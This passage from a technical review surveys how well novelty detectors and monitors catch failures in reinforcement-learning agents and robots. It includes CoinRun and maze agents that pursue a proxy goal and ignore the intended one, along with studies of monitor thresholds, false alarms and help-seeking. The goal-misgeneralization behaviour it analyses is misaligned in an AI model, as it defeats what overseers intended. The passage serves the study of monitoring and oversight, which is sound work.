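These AUROCs compare each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free flight. This control matters because some scores rise towards the end of any flight. A detector called Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, had an average AUROC of 0.901 without the control and 0.539 with it.

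The experimenters applied the first five faults in the table to recordings of finished flights, so the agent never reacted to them. Those results show whether a detector flags corrupted data, but not whether it would do so in time to save the craft. For the other four faults, the agent flew the faulty craft.

### Why does a density over states miss changes in what actions do?

The probability of one step of a trajectory has three factors:

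p(s, a, s′) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

A fault in the engines changes p(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching the next state s′ after taking action a in the current state s, but a density over states measures only p(s), how likely the current state is.

Suppose the craft is falling at 1.0 metres per second and a burst from the main engine normally slows it to 0.9. With a faulty engine, the same burst slows it to 0.8. The craft often falls at 0.8 metres per second on ordinary flights, so the new state's density is normal. Only the combination of the old speed, the burst and the new speed is unusual. Delayed observations cause the same difficulty, because each one shows a state the craft passed through a moment earlier.

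A state density can still catch an engine fault once the fault has pushed the craft into unusual states. Kernel density ranked first on the stuck actuator for this reason, but Mittag and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean the detector can identify a broken actuator. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, also found a large gap between the two approaches.

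 Its results put kernel density at 0.51 to 0.55 and the error of a forward prediction model at 0.69 to 0.87.

PEDM does take the action into account, yet it reached only 0.636 on action-conditioned dynamics. The labels probably explain part of this. The fault acts only when the main engine fires, but the benchmark counts every step after the onset as anomalous. If the engine fires on a quarter of the steps and the remaining steps score like ordinary ones, even a detector that ranks every altered step above every ordinary one gets an AUROC of

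0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

The labels don't explain why PEDM never raised an alarm for this fault.

### Ranking well and alarming early

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee an early alarm, because an alarm sounds only when a score crosses a fixed threshold. Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score from any held-out ordinary step. For most other detectors, they used a high percentile of the ordinary scores.

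Suppose 10,000 ordinary steps all score between 1 and 3, except one that scores 20. A fault then raises every score to 8. The AUROC is almost 1, but with the threshold at 20 the alarm never sounds. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile would catch the fault at once, but about 1% of ordinary steps would set off false alarms.

This explains why PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 on dynamics scaling but took 297 steps to raise an alarm. The time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but needed only 27 steps. A short delay can also be misleading. On action-conditioned dynamics, a detector that adds up small deviations over time was the fastest to raise an alarm, taking 146 steps on average. Its AUROC was 0.470, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so its alarms were probably not responses to the fault.

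None of the nine faults changes what the agent should aim for, which is still to land on the pad. They affect only whether the craft's sensors and engines work as they did in training. The closest equivalent of a moved coin would be a moved landing pad. The agent's eight readings don't include the pad's position, so if it flew to the old site, they would be almost the same as on an ordinary flight, at least until it touched down. A detector that uses only those readings and the agent's actions couldn't give an early warning.

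The results also come from one game and one trained agent, with eight numbers per observation instead of an image.

### An earlier warning about benchmarks

A detector's rank can depend on which faults the experimenters choose. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier tests added fresh random noise at every step or made a constant change, such as stronger gravity. Real faults often cause errors that are correlated over time, as when a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in frame after frame.

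They trained agents on simple control tasks with random noise already present. Partway through a test episode, they made the noise at each step depend on the noise one or two steps before, without changing its magnitude. One-step dependence has the form

Y_t = φ · Y_{t−1} + ε_t

where Y_t is the noise at step t, ε_t is a fresh random value and φ sets how strongly the noise persists. Any single noisy reading could still have come from training, so a density over single observations would have little to go on.

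PEDM, the leading detector at the time, did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the environment itself. Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which computes many statistics over a window of ten steps and measures how easily random splits of the data isolate the result. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 28 of the 30 settings. A version that accumulates evidence over time also raised alarms much sooner than PEDM. On a pole-balancing task with light noise, it took 23 steps to raise an alarm, while the equivalent version of PEDM took 139.

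The ranking reversed on severe faults of the older kind. In the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on these faults, and DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. So a detector that works on one family of faults may fail on another, even within the same simple task.

### Flows on robots

In *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) fitted a normalizing flow to the category scores that an object detector assigns to each object in a picture. They avoided raw pixels because of the reversal described earlier. An ordinary flow also has trouble with data in separate clusters. It uses a smooth invertible map, which can't split a single bell curve, so it leaves thin bridges of false density between the clusters. The researchers therefore replaced the bell curve with a learned distribution that can have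 several peaks. This raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.946 on one collection of photographs with unfamiliar objects, and from 0.924 to 0.934 on another.

The method also ran on a flying inspection robot, where it added little computing time. But it evaluates objects one image at a time and does not account for the robot's actions.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) monitored the robot's whole task in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. Their robots learned by imitating human demonstrations. The monitor, FAIL-Detect, can use various scores, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. A flow learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. Each observation O combines features of the camera images with the robot's joint and gripper readings. For a new observation, the flow f estimates the corresponding noise in a single step, and the score is its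 squared length:

Z = O + f(O), score = ‖Z‖²

A long Z means an unusual observation. The score leaves out the volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. According to *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), computing a diffusion model's likelihood takes about 1,000 steps, which is slow for a monitor that has to keep up with an agent.

FAIL-Detect uses conformal prediction to set its threshold from successful runs. This limits the false-alarm rate as long as future successful runs resemble the earlier ones. The threshold varies during the task because some stages normally produce higher scores than others.

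The simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. The experimenters created a shift by raising the camera 10 centimetres partway through. Real robots folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, with shifts such as a towel that was crumpled or a new colour. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. This measure is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. These results use the best score for each setting, so an operator who had to choose one score in advance could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

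On average, the fastest scores raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished. That is early enough to stop a robot from continuing a failed task, but not necessarily early enough to prevent the failure. In one example, the alarm came as a nut slipped from the gripper.

Thresholds set under familiar conditions worked in simulation but often failed on the real robots. When the starting conditions changed, some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but an operator can collect such runs only after learning what the new conditions are. Xu and colleagues also found that the scores sometimes relied on simple facts such as whether the gripper was open and made little use of the images.

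### Unfamiliar but harmless

False alarms are a bigger problem for robots that cope well with new situations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, using large models that carry out many tasks from written instructions. They changed object layouts and camera angles in simulation, and put fruit or a pan in the background of a real robot's workspace. The robots often succeeded anyway, but LogpZO raised false alarms on 42% of the successful runs.

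Their own method trains two copies of the robot's policy and measures how much the copies' actions differ. An unfamiliar background affects this measure less if both copies still choose the same action. The method raised no alarm on 81% of successful runs, and its balanced accuracy was 72%, 8 percentage points above logpZO's.

### Scoring what an action did

A flow can also model transitions, which addresses the weakness of state densities on the lunar lander. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their flow estimates

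p(view four steps later | recent views, commanded actions)

where each view is a compressed camera image. The monitor runs the flow backwards from the view that actually followed and uses the squared length of the resulting noise as its score, much as logpZO does.

They set each threshold at the highest score seen in 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is like those 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

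The tests covered four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. They included 320 failed runs, spanning 20 kinds of failure, and 80 successful runs. The table shows some of the results from the robot's wrist camera.

| Failure | Transitions with actions | Transitions without actions | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves differently from the command | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
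| Camera freezes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Blood covers the lens | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All failures | 95.6% | 83.4% | 61.9% |
| False alarms | 2.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

All three scores catch blood on the lens because the image itself is unfamiliar. The frozen camera is a real example of the jammed camera described earlier. An unchanging image is normal when the robot isn't moving, so it is suspicious only when the robot has been told to move.

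When the full method caught a failure, it raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the onset. Over four training runs with different random seeds, it caught 93.4% of failures with 4.7% false alarms, so the headline result slightly overstates its typical performance. The demonstrations came from a single operator working on synthetic tissue.

*Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) describes a related score for the actions an agent proposes. Given the current camera image, the method runs a flow model trained on expert behaviour backwards to convert a proposed action into a noise vector. A long vector marks the action as unusual for that scene.

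### A robot that reaches for the wrong place

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called RC-NF, a normalizing flow that models how objects move, given the robot's state and assigned task. It can respond within 100 milliseconds. They tested it on a gripper that stays open, a gripper that loses its hold, and a robot that moves towards the wrong compartment of a desk organizer. The last test comes close to a wrong goal.

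FAIL-Detect had an AUROC of 0.788 on the open gripper but 0.656 on the wrong compartment. Three general-purpose vision-language models scored above 0.85 on both gripper faults but between 0.49 and 0.53 on the wrong compartment, about the same as guessing. RC-NF scored higher than all of them on every type of fault.

However, Zhou and colleagues caused the error deliberately. Their monitor also receives the assigned task as an input and has learned from demonstrations what success at that task looks like. A monitor fitted to CoinRun's training levels would have no such standard, because those levels fit both goals.

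### What do the successes have in common?

The detectors succeed when the fault greatly changes the observed state or the transitions between states. On the lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues varied only the size of one fault. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when each change of state was 2.2 times its normal size, but 0.608 when it was 1.15 times.

The camera's position similarly affected failure detection on the surgical robots. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, Huang and colleagues' method caught 46.2% of failures, less than half its rate with the wrist camera. Many failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which takes up much less of the wider picture.

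Some benchmark faults are large enough for very simple methods to detect. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only the average of an episode's observations and a measure of its similarity to the training data. Their detector matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests, with about 600 times less computation.

Moving the coin changes little of the frame and doesn't change the game's physics. Because the physics is the same, a model of transitions would predict the effects of the agent's actions as accurately as it did in training, even while the agent ran past the coin.

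## What happened when novelty detectors were tried on agents with the wrong goal?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried novelty detectors on the CoinRun failure. Their agent could ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations, but it rarely did so when it saw the misplaced coin.

One agent trained on ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and learned to run to the wall. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the expert. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one step.

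Asking for help takes up a supervisor's time, so Trinh and colleagues compared methods that asked on the same share of steps. The better method is the one that gets the coin more often.

### Asking when the agent is unsure what to do

The first detectors measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. A policy network gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The agent asked for help if its highest probability or logit was low, if the probability or logit of the action it had sampled was low, or if the probabilities were spread evenly over many actions (high entropy).

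With each of the five signals, the agent got the coin more often than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. No signal was significantly better than the others. But most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin, which is too late for a warning. The agent seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

The thresholds give another sign that the signals hardly registered the shift. Trinh and colleagues set them at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile means asking on 20% of ordinary steps. On levels with a moved coin, the agent again asked on very nearly 20% of steps, and other percentiles matched just as closely. If the match were exact, the scores would have the same distribution in both kinds of level, and the AUROC for telling their steps apart would be 0.5. (The comparison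 is a little rough, because the expert's actions affected which situations the agent met.)

### Deep SVDD

Trinh and colleagues then looked for anomalies in what the agent sees, using a method called Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a neural network g to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a fixed point c, so that they fill a small sphere around it. The score of a new input is its distance from the centre:

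score(x) = ‖g(x) − c‖

Deep SVDD treats an input as unfamiliar when its features lie far from a fixed center. It does not estimate a density, so its score is not a probability and a change of coordinates adds no volume term.

Like a density model, though, g can fit the training frames well whether or not it learns that the coin is beside the wall. It would give a moved coin a high score only if it had learned this.

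Trinh and colleagues collected frames from ordinary levels and fitted one version of Deep SVDD to the raw images and another to the agent's features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its policy network. The raw-image version was barely better than the action signals. They suggest this is because the coin covers too few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters. The feature version did clearly better, and its requests were spread over the whole level instead of coming at the end. But they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

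Deep SVDD's advantage therefore seems to have come from the timing of its requests for help, not from noticing the coin. An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly outperformed the action signals and did about as well as Deep SVDD. Random requests, like Deep SVDD's, fall throughout the level, so some come early enough for the expert to steer the agent towards the coin.

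### How much better could a monitor do?

Trinh and colleagues trained two other policies that chose only whether the agent or the expert should act at each step. They trained both directly on levels with moved coins, which an operator could not do without knowing what shift was coming. Both policies did far better than all the detectors, and better than the expert playing alone.

| What the policy reads | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
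|---|---|---|
| Raw frames | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that read raw frames consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. So the frames contain enough information to detect the misplaced coin, even though it is small. But this policy had an advantage that no novelty detector has, because it learned from reward on the test levels that the coin mattered.

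The policy that took the agent's features as input seemed to ignore the coin. It tended to request help near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in these levels were on ledges, and the agent would otherwise often jump over them, so requesting help there can raise the score even if the policy can't detect coins. A help-seeking agent can evidently earn a high score without detecting the shift, so a high score from one of the other methods doesn't prove that it detected the shift either.

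### A second study with a different winner

*Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert* (2026), by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, repeated the CoinRun experiment. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, one of the experimenters, summarizes the results in a plot without exact figures. The study was still under submission when Plaut wrote the agenda.

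The two best methods asked for help either when the agent's highest action probability was low or with a fixed probability at every step (Plaut calls the second method the heuristic). Deep SVDD and an ensemble (a group of networks whose disagreement usually serves as the score) did no better than random asking. These results seem to conflict with the earlier study, in which random asking beat the action signals, but the two studies define "random" differently and differ in what happens after a request.

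| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| After a request | The expert chooses one action | The mentor plays the rest of the level |
| Asking at random at every step | Called the random baseline; beats the action signals | Called the heuristic; one of the two best methods |
| Deciding at random at the start of the level | Not reported | Called the random baseline |
| Asking when the highest action probability is low | Worse than asking at random at every step | One of the two best methods |
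| Deep SVDD | About as good as asking at random at every step | No better than deciding at random at the start |

Randomly deciding at each step whether to ask for help did well in both studies, under different names. The studies disagree about the action probabilities, probably because they differ in who keeps control after a request. An agent that asks at the wall needs to go back for the coin. In the first study, the expert controls only one step at a time, and the agent runs back to the wall as soon as it regains control, so the trip to the coin takes many requests. In the second, the mentor keeps control, so one request at the wall is enough. A late request was therefore much more useful in the second study, even though it came no earlier.

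The ensemble's poor result is relevant to the proposal by Shah and colleagues to keep several models and defer to a human where they disagree. If all the networks learn from levels where the coin is by the wall, they may all learn to run right, and they will then still agree when the coin is moved. Plaut doesn't describe how the ensemble worked, so this is only a possible explanation.

Differences between methods were also small. The plot covers average returns from about 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin was again worth 10 points, even the agent without help got it in roughly four-fifths of the levels, presumably because the coin often lay on its route. Most levels with a moved coin therefore did not lead to a wrong-goal failure, and a perfect method could raise the average by only a point or two.

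### Why does asking at random work?

Plaut explains the heuristic as saying that an agent should probably ask if it has worked on a level for a long time without solving it. This depends on CoinRun hardly punishing the wrong goal. Reaching the wall earns nothing but doesn't end the level, so the agent stays there and has another chance to ask at every further step.

Suppose the agent asks with a probability of 1% at each step. The chance that it has asked at least once by step T is

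1 − 0.99^T

Suppose also that a level lasts 40 steps if the agent happens to get the coin, and that otherwise the agent reaches the wall at step 80 and the level times out at step 500.

| Level | Length in steps | Chance of a request |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the coin | 40 | 33% |
| The agent misses the coin and waits at the wall | 500 | 99% |
| The agent misses the coin and the wall kills it | 80 | 55% |

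When the wall is harmless, the heuristic triggers a request for help in nearly every level where the agent needs it and in only a third of the others. It does this without using any observations of the game, because failed levels last longer. Deciding at random at the start of each level would trigger requests equally often in both kinds of level. If the wall were deadly, the heuristic would lose much of its advantage, and the mentor would come too late in 45% of the levels where the agent misses the coin.

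The heuristic, which scored among the best methods in the second study, looks even weaker as a warning. In the earlier example, the coin came into view at step 20 and the agent passed it at step 37. With a 1% chance of a request at each step, the first request falls between those two points, in time to be a useful warning, in only 13% of the failed levels. It comes before the coin is visible in 18% and after the agent has passed it in 68%.

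Plaut recognizes the problem and proposes a version of CoinRun in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. Existing experiments already include one that penalizes the wrong goal. In DeepMind (2022), an agent follows its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order, and the paper notes that the agent can observe the negative reward it is receiving. In that experiment, the agent would lose more reward with every step it waited for a random request.

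### Is the trouble specific to wrong goals?

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) also includes random asking and Deep SVDD in a much broader comparison. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. The agent masters easier or more familiar versions in training, then faces larger grids, harder levels or new objects with an expert available.

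CoinRun is one of the games, but the benchmark shifts it from easy levels to hard ones, and the description includes no change in the coin's position. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an agent can detect when a task exceeds its skill. Each step under the expert's control incurs a penalty equal to a fraction of the average reward per step, and the final score combines results for a range of penalties.

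No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random was among the strongest methods. Signals based on the agent's logits clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Some detectors did nearly as well as policies trained on the test environments, for example in a grid world where the agent has to cross a gap in a field of lava. But no detector came close to those policies in any of the robot tasks.

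These results suggest that Deep SVDD failed in CoinRun partly because of weaknesses in the method and its set-up, since it also struggled with ordinary changes in difficulty. Danesh and colleagues left its settings at a software library's defaults. The February 2025 version of their paper also describes it inconsistently. In the main text, the agent hands over control when an input looks anomalous, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would normally mean handing over control on the most familiar inputs. This may just be a writing error, but it makes the comparison harder to trust. One poorly performing detector is weak evidence that novelty detection in general can't work on wrong-goal agents.

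Choosing thresholds was also difficult. Danesh and colleagues did it without access to the test environments. They simulated the shift by training a deliberately weaker agent and using the ordinary agent as the expert on familiar levels. In most environments this worked nearly as well as choosing the threshold under the real test conditions, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

### Does the agent see the coin at all?

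Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no monitor that uses only those features could detect that the coin has moved, however well it models them. They attribute this to PPO, which they think fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. The coin's position fits that description in training, because an agent that runs to the wall gets the coin without having to look for it.

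Their evidence is indirect. A policy that took the features as input learned to ask near ledges, but a policy can fail to use information in its input. A more direct test would train a small classifier to predict from the features alone whether a coin is in view, and they report no such test. They also took the features from a late layer, where the network has already reduced the picture to what it needs to choose an action, so an earlier layer might still contain information about the coin.

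YRC-Bench offers some evidence that an agent trained only to do a task by itself doesn't acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. Danesh and colleagues infer this from results in 15 of the benchmark's 19 environments, where policies trained on the test conditions did better when they could read raw observations than when they had only the agent's features or action probabilities.

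Evidence from a maze agent appears to point the other way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mice that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO, with the cheese placed anywhere in the 5-by-5 top right corner of the maze. About halfway through the mouse's network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, that roughly correspond to the layout of the picture. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was.

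To check that the channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the activations in them with activations recorded in another maze. They then looked at the mouse's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The swap changed that action in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation in one channel could also draw the mouse towards a chosen spot, as if the cheese were there, although this didn't work everywhere in the maze.

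The effect was much weaker away from those decisive squares. Across every free square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The 11 cheese channels also don't account for all of the cheese's effect on the mouse, because moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing those channels did.

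So an agent can pursue the wrong goal while its features still represent the right one. The CoinRun agent's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show what its features contain, though Trinh and colleagues may still be right about CoinRun. During training, the cheese moved around within its corner, so the mouse had to see it to collect it quickly, whereas the coin was always in the same place beside the wall.

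A better comparison would be with agents trained with the cheese in nearly the same place every time. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents, each with the cheese in a corner region between 1 and 15 squares wide. Mini and colleagues mention that the agents trained with regions one and two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the corner area. If those two agents lack cheese channels, Trinh and colleagues' explanation becomes considerably more plausible, but Mini and colleagues searched for the channels only in the agent trained with the 5-by-5 region.

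### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies tested a normalizing flow, a typicality test or a complexity-corrected likelihood on an agent with the wrong goal. Deep SVDD's results don't establish how well a density model would perform, because the two methods can rank the same frames differently. Researchers could run these tests in existing environments with fairly modest computing power.

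The first step would be to measure how much a moved coin changes the density. An experimenter would fit a flow to frames from ordinary CoinRun levels, then take new levels and render each one twice, once with the coin beside the end wall and once with it moved. Only the coin differs between the two versions, so any difference in log p is due to the coin. The experimenter would then compare the average difference with the spread between ordinary levels, using measured values in place of the invented figures of 50 and 5,000 bits used earlier. Some frames should show the moved coin but not the end wall, because a detector that responds only to the bare wall responds too late.

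One could test typicality, the complexity correction and the background ratio on the same frames. The baselines would be Deep SVDD, the highest action probability and both kinds of random asking. Including harmless changes, such as new background colours, would show how many alarms have nothing to do with the goal.

Each detector would then monitor the agent during play, using a threshold chosen on ordinary levels to give a fixed false-alarm rate per level. The main result would be the share of wrong-goal episodes in which the first alarm came in time. Average reward should be a secondary measure, because an agent can score well by asking for help near ledges or waiting at the wall. Plaut's deadly version of the game would make reward more informative. If about 15% of 1,000 levels ended in a wrong-goal failure, there would be about 150 such episodes, enough to estimate the share of timely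 alarms to within about 8 percentage points. The experiment would also need several agents and several flows, since one training run of either may be unusual.

A test in mazes would show how far the cheese has to move before the novelty score changes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a level generator that places the cheese anywhere within a corner region of adjustable size, from a single square up to the full width of 13 squares. A density fitted to mazes with the cheese in one square could then score mazes with the cheese at increasing distances. The two-object mazes of Brown and Young could also be used to test whether novelty scores predict what an agent will choose, since Brown and Young already have hundreds of agents with known preferences.

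In mazes, a novelty detector might give some warning. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The further the cheese was from its usual place, the less likely the mouse was to reach it, so a novelty score that rose with this distance would give some information about the coming failure. A prediction based only on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner was right 77.3% of the time, and adding two distances from the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split raised this to 82.4%. But 77.3% is only about 6 percentage points better than always predicting that the mouse will reach the cheese, so even a detector that measured the displacement perfectly would often be wrong about what the mouse does next.

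## Does it help to model learned features or behaviour instead of raw observations?

The experiment just proposed would fit a density to the game's frames. An operator could instead fit one to the features that a neural network extracts from each frame, or to the agent's behaviour. Modelling features helps only if they still reflect the change that matters. To benefit from modelling behaviour, the operator needs a trustworthy example of correct behaviour for comparison.

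### Densities over features

An encoder is a network that turns an image x into a shorter list of numbers z = E(x), called its features. To build a detector, an operator passes the familiar images through a pretrained encoder and fits a flow or diffusion model to the resulting features. The alarm rule is the same, with log p(z) in place of log p(x).

The strongest results for this approach come from Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. When they fitted a diffusion model to CIFAR-10 photographs, it showed the usual reversal and gave house numbers the higher likelihood. When they fitted it to a CIFAR-10 classifier's features instead, the photographs generally got the higher likelihood. They then used ImageNet as the familiar data and tested four collections of novel images. The table gives the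 AUROC for four encoders. Only ViT was trained on labelled images.

| Encoder | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.943 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.914 | 0.952 |
| DINOv2 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.932 |
| DINO | 0.966 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.798 | 0.872 |
| MAE | 0.891 | 0.414 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.638 |

With ViT, the next best method that needed no labels averaged 0.929. Giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted categories raised its average to 0.964, slightly above the best competitor's 0.962. The diffusion model is also fast, scoring about 1,500 feature vectors per second.

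But the encoder mattered more than the detector. All three methods that Ding and colleagues tried on MAE's features averaged between 0.63 and 0.67. They also tested tumour detection in microscope images, with healthy tissue as the familiar data. An encoder trained on such images gave an AUROC of 0.894, while DINO, trained on ordinary photographs, gave 0.613.

*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) fitted Glow to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.961 for house numbers, a pair on which pixel likelihoods fail badly, and 0.859 for CIFAR-100. With a ResNet50 ImageNet classifier, it was 0.982 for textures, well above the 0.904 of the best competing method. Glow clearly lost on the other three collections. For example, it scored 0.818 on iNaturalist and 0.725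 on photographs of places, where the same competitor scored 0.964 and 0.919.

Training the flow for longer worsened detection. In one example, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after one pass through the data to 0.844 after about 1,000. Cook and colleagues therefore stopped after one pass, but the best stopping point depended on the novel images, which an operator doesn't have. With DINOv2, however, Ding and colleagues found that a better fit went with better detection. So a good fit to features predicts detection no more reliably than a good fit to pixels does.

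### What the encoder keeps

Li and colleagues estimated how well any detector could do with a given set of features. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which gave it information that a real detector never has. The classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet from similar pictures of other categories was still more than 0.05 short of perfect, even with features from the largest encoder they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit on linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

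A smaller experiment shows how learned features can lose information. A network was trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then shown dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537.

Even when features contain the difference between familiar and novel images, a detector can miss it among many other differences. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose a smaller set of directions in feature space, the AUROC of the same distance-based detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between collections of novel images, and the 32 that worked well for one collection made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist.

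This effect can be large. Suppose an encoder produces 768 features, which for familiar images are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a novel image shifts one of them by 3. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of 0.97. A density over all 768 in effect adds up their squares, and the random variation in that sum is much larger than the increase caused by the shift, so the AUROC falls to 0.56. With only 32 features, including the shifted one, it would be about 0.76.

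A monitor for a wrong-goal agent faces both difficulties. The agent's own network is the most convenient encoder because it is already running, but the CoinRun agent's features appear not to encode the coin. If so, no density over those features can detect that the coin has moved. The maze agent's features do encode the cheese, mainly in 11 of the 128 channels at one layer. A density over the whole layer would mix those 11 with the other 117, much as in the calculation above.

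A general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2 wasn't trained to play CoinRun, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same details as the agent. It may miss others, since the result on tumours shows that an encoder trained on ordinary photographs can do badly on unusual pictures. The paired levels proposed earlier, which differ only in the coin's position, would provide a simple test. If a linear classifier can't distinguish the two versions using the encoder's features, a density model fitted to the same features is unlikely to succeed.

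### Typical of which agent?

A monitor can also model behaviour. One option is a density over actions given the current state, p(a | s), which gives an unusual action a high score of −log p(a | s). Another is the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · average of Σ_t γ^t · [the agent is in s and takes a at step t]

The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to 1.

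A density model of behaviour can miss an agent pursuing its proxy goal, because the agent is doing what it did in training. The CoinRun agent learned to run right and jump over obstacles, and it still does so when the coin has moved. Suppose a density fitted to its training runs gives moving right a probability of 98% at one point in a level and turning back 2%. Running past the coin then scores 0.03 bits of surprise, and turning back to fetch it scores 5.6 bits. A monitor using this density would be more likely to raise an alarm if the agent went back for the coin, as intended, than if it ran past.

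Consistent with this, Trinh and colleagues found that their agent's uncertainty about its actions hardly changed when the coin moved. The agent's behaviour eventually becomes unusual, because it waits at the bare wall, where a training level would have ended. An occupancy density could register the long wait, but by then the agent has missed the coin.

To expose the wrong goal in time, the density needs a reference policy known to pursue the intended goal, recorded in situations where the two goals call for different actions. The levels with randomly placed coins on which Trinh and colleagues trained their expert are one example. Recordings from ordinary levels are not enough. An expert who wants the coin also runs right on those levels, so the recordings don't show what to do when the coin is elsewhere.

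An operator with a trusted policy could deploy it instead of the agent. A separate monitor makes sense if the trusted policy is slower, more expensive or less skilled than the agent, as a human supervisor might be.

### An intruder among robots

Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) had a suitable reference in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, which studied teams of 3 to 20 robots that spread out to watch over an area. A normal robot repeatedly moves towards the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. An antagonist's goal is to occupy one particular spot, which drives the other robots away and leaves the spot unwatched.

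A normalizing flow estimated the density of each robot's next move, given its distance and direction from the other robots and from the edges of the area. The training data were 350 simulated runs in which every robot did its job. The monitor averaged the log-density over all n moves a robot had made so far and raised an alarm if

(1/n) Σ log p(a_t | s_t) < h

The simulations covered five kinds of antagonist, with 1,000 runs of each. One drove straight to its target. Another behaved normally at first and then moved towards its target in small steps, and a third reported false positions until it arrived. The monitor caught at least 80% of each kind while flagging fewer than 5% of normal robots. Results in 206 runs with real robots were similar, though the monitor caught somewhat fewer antagonists.

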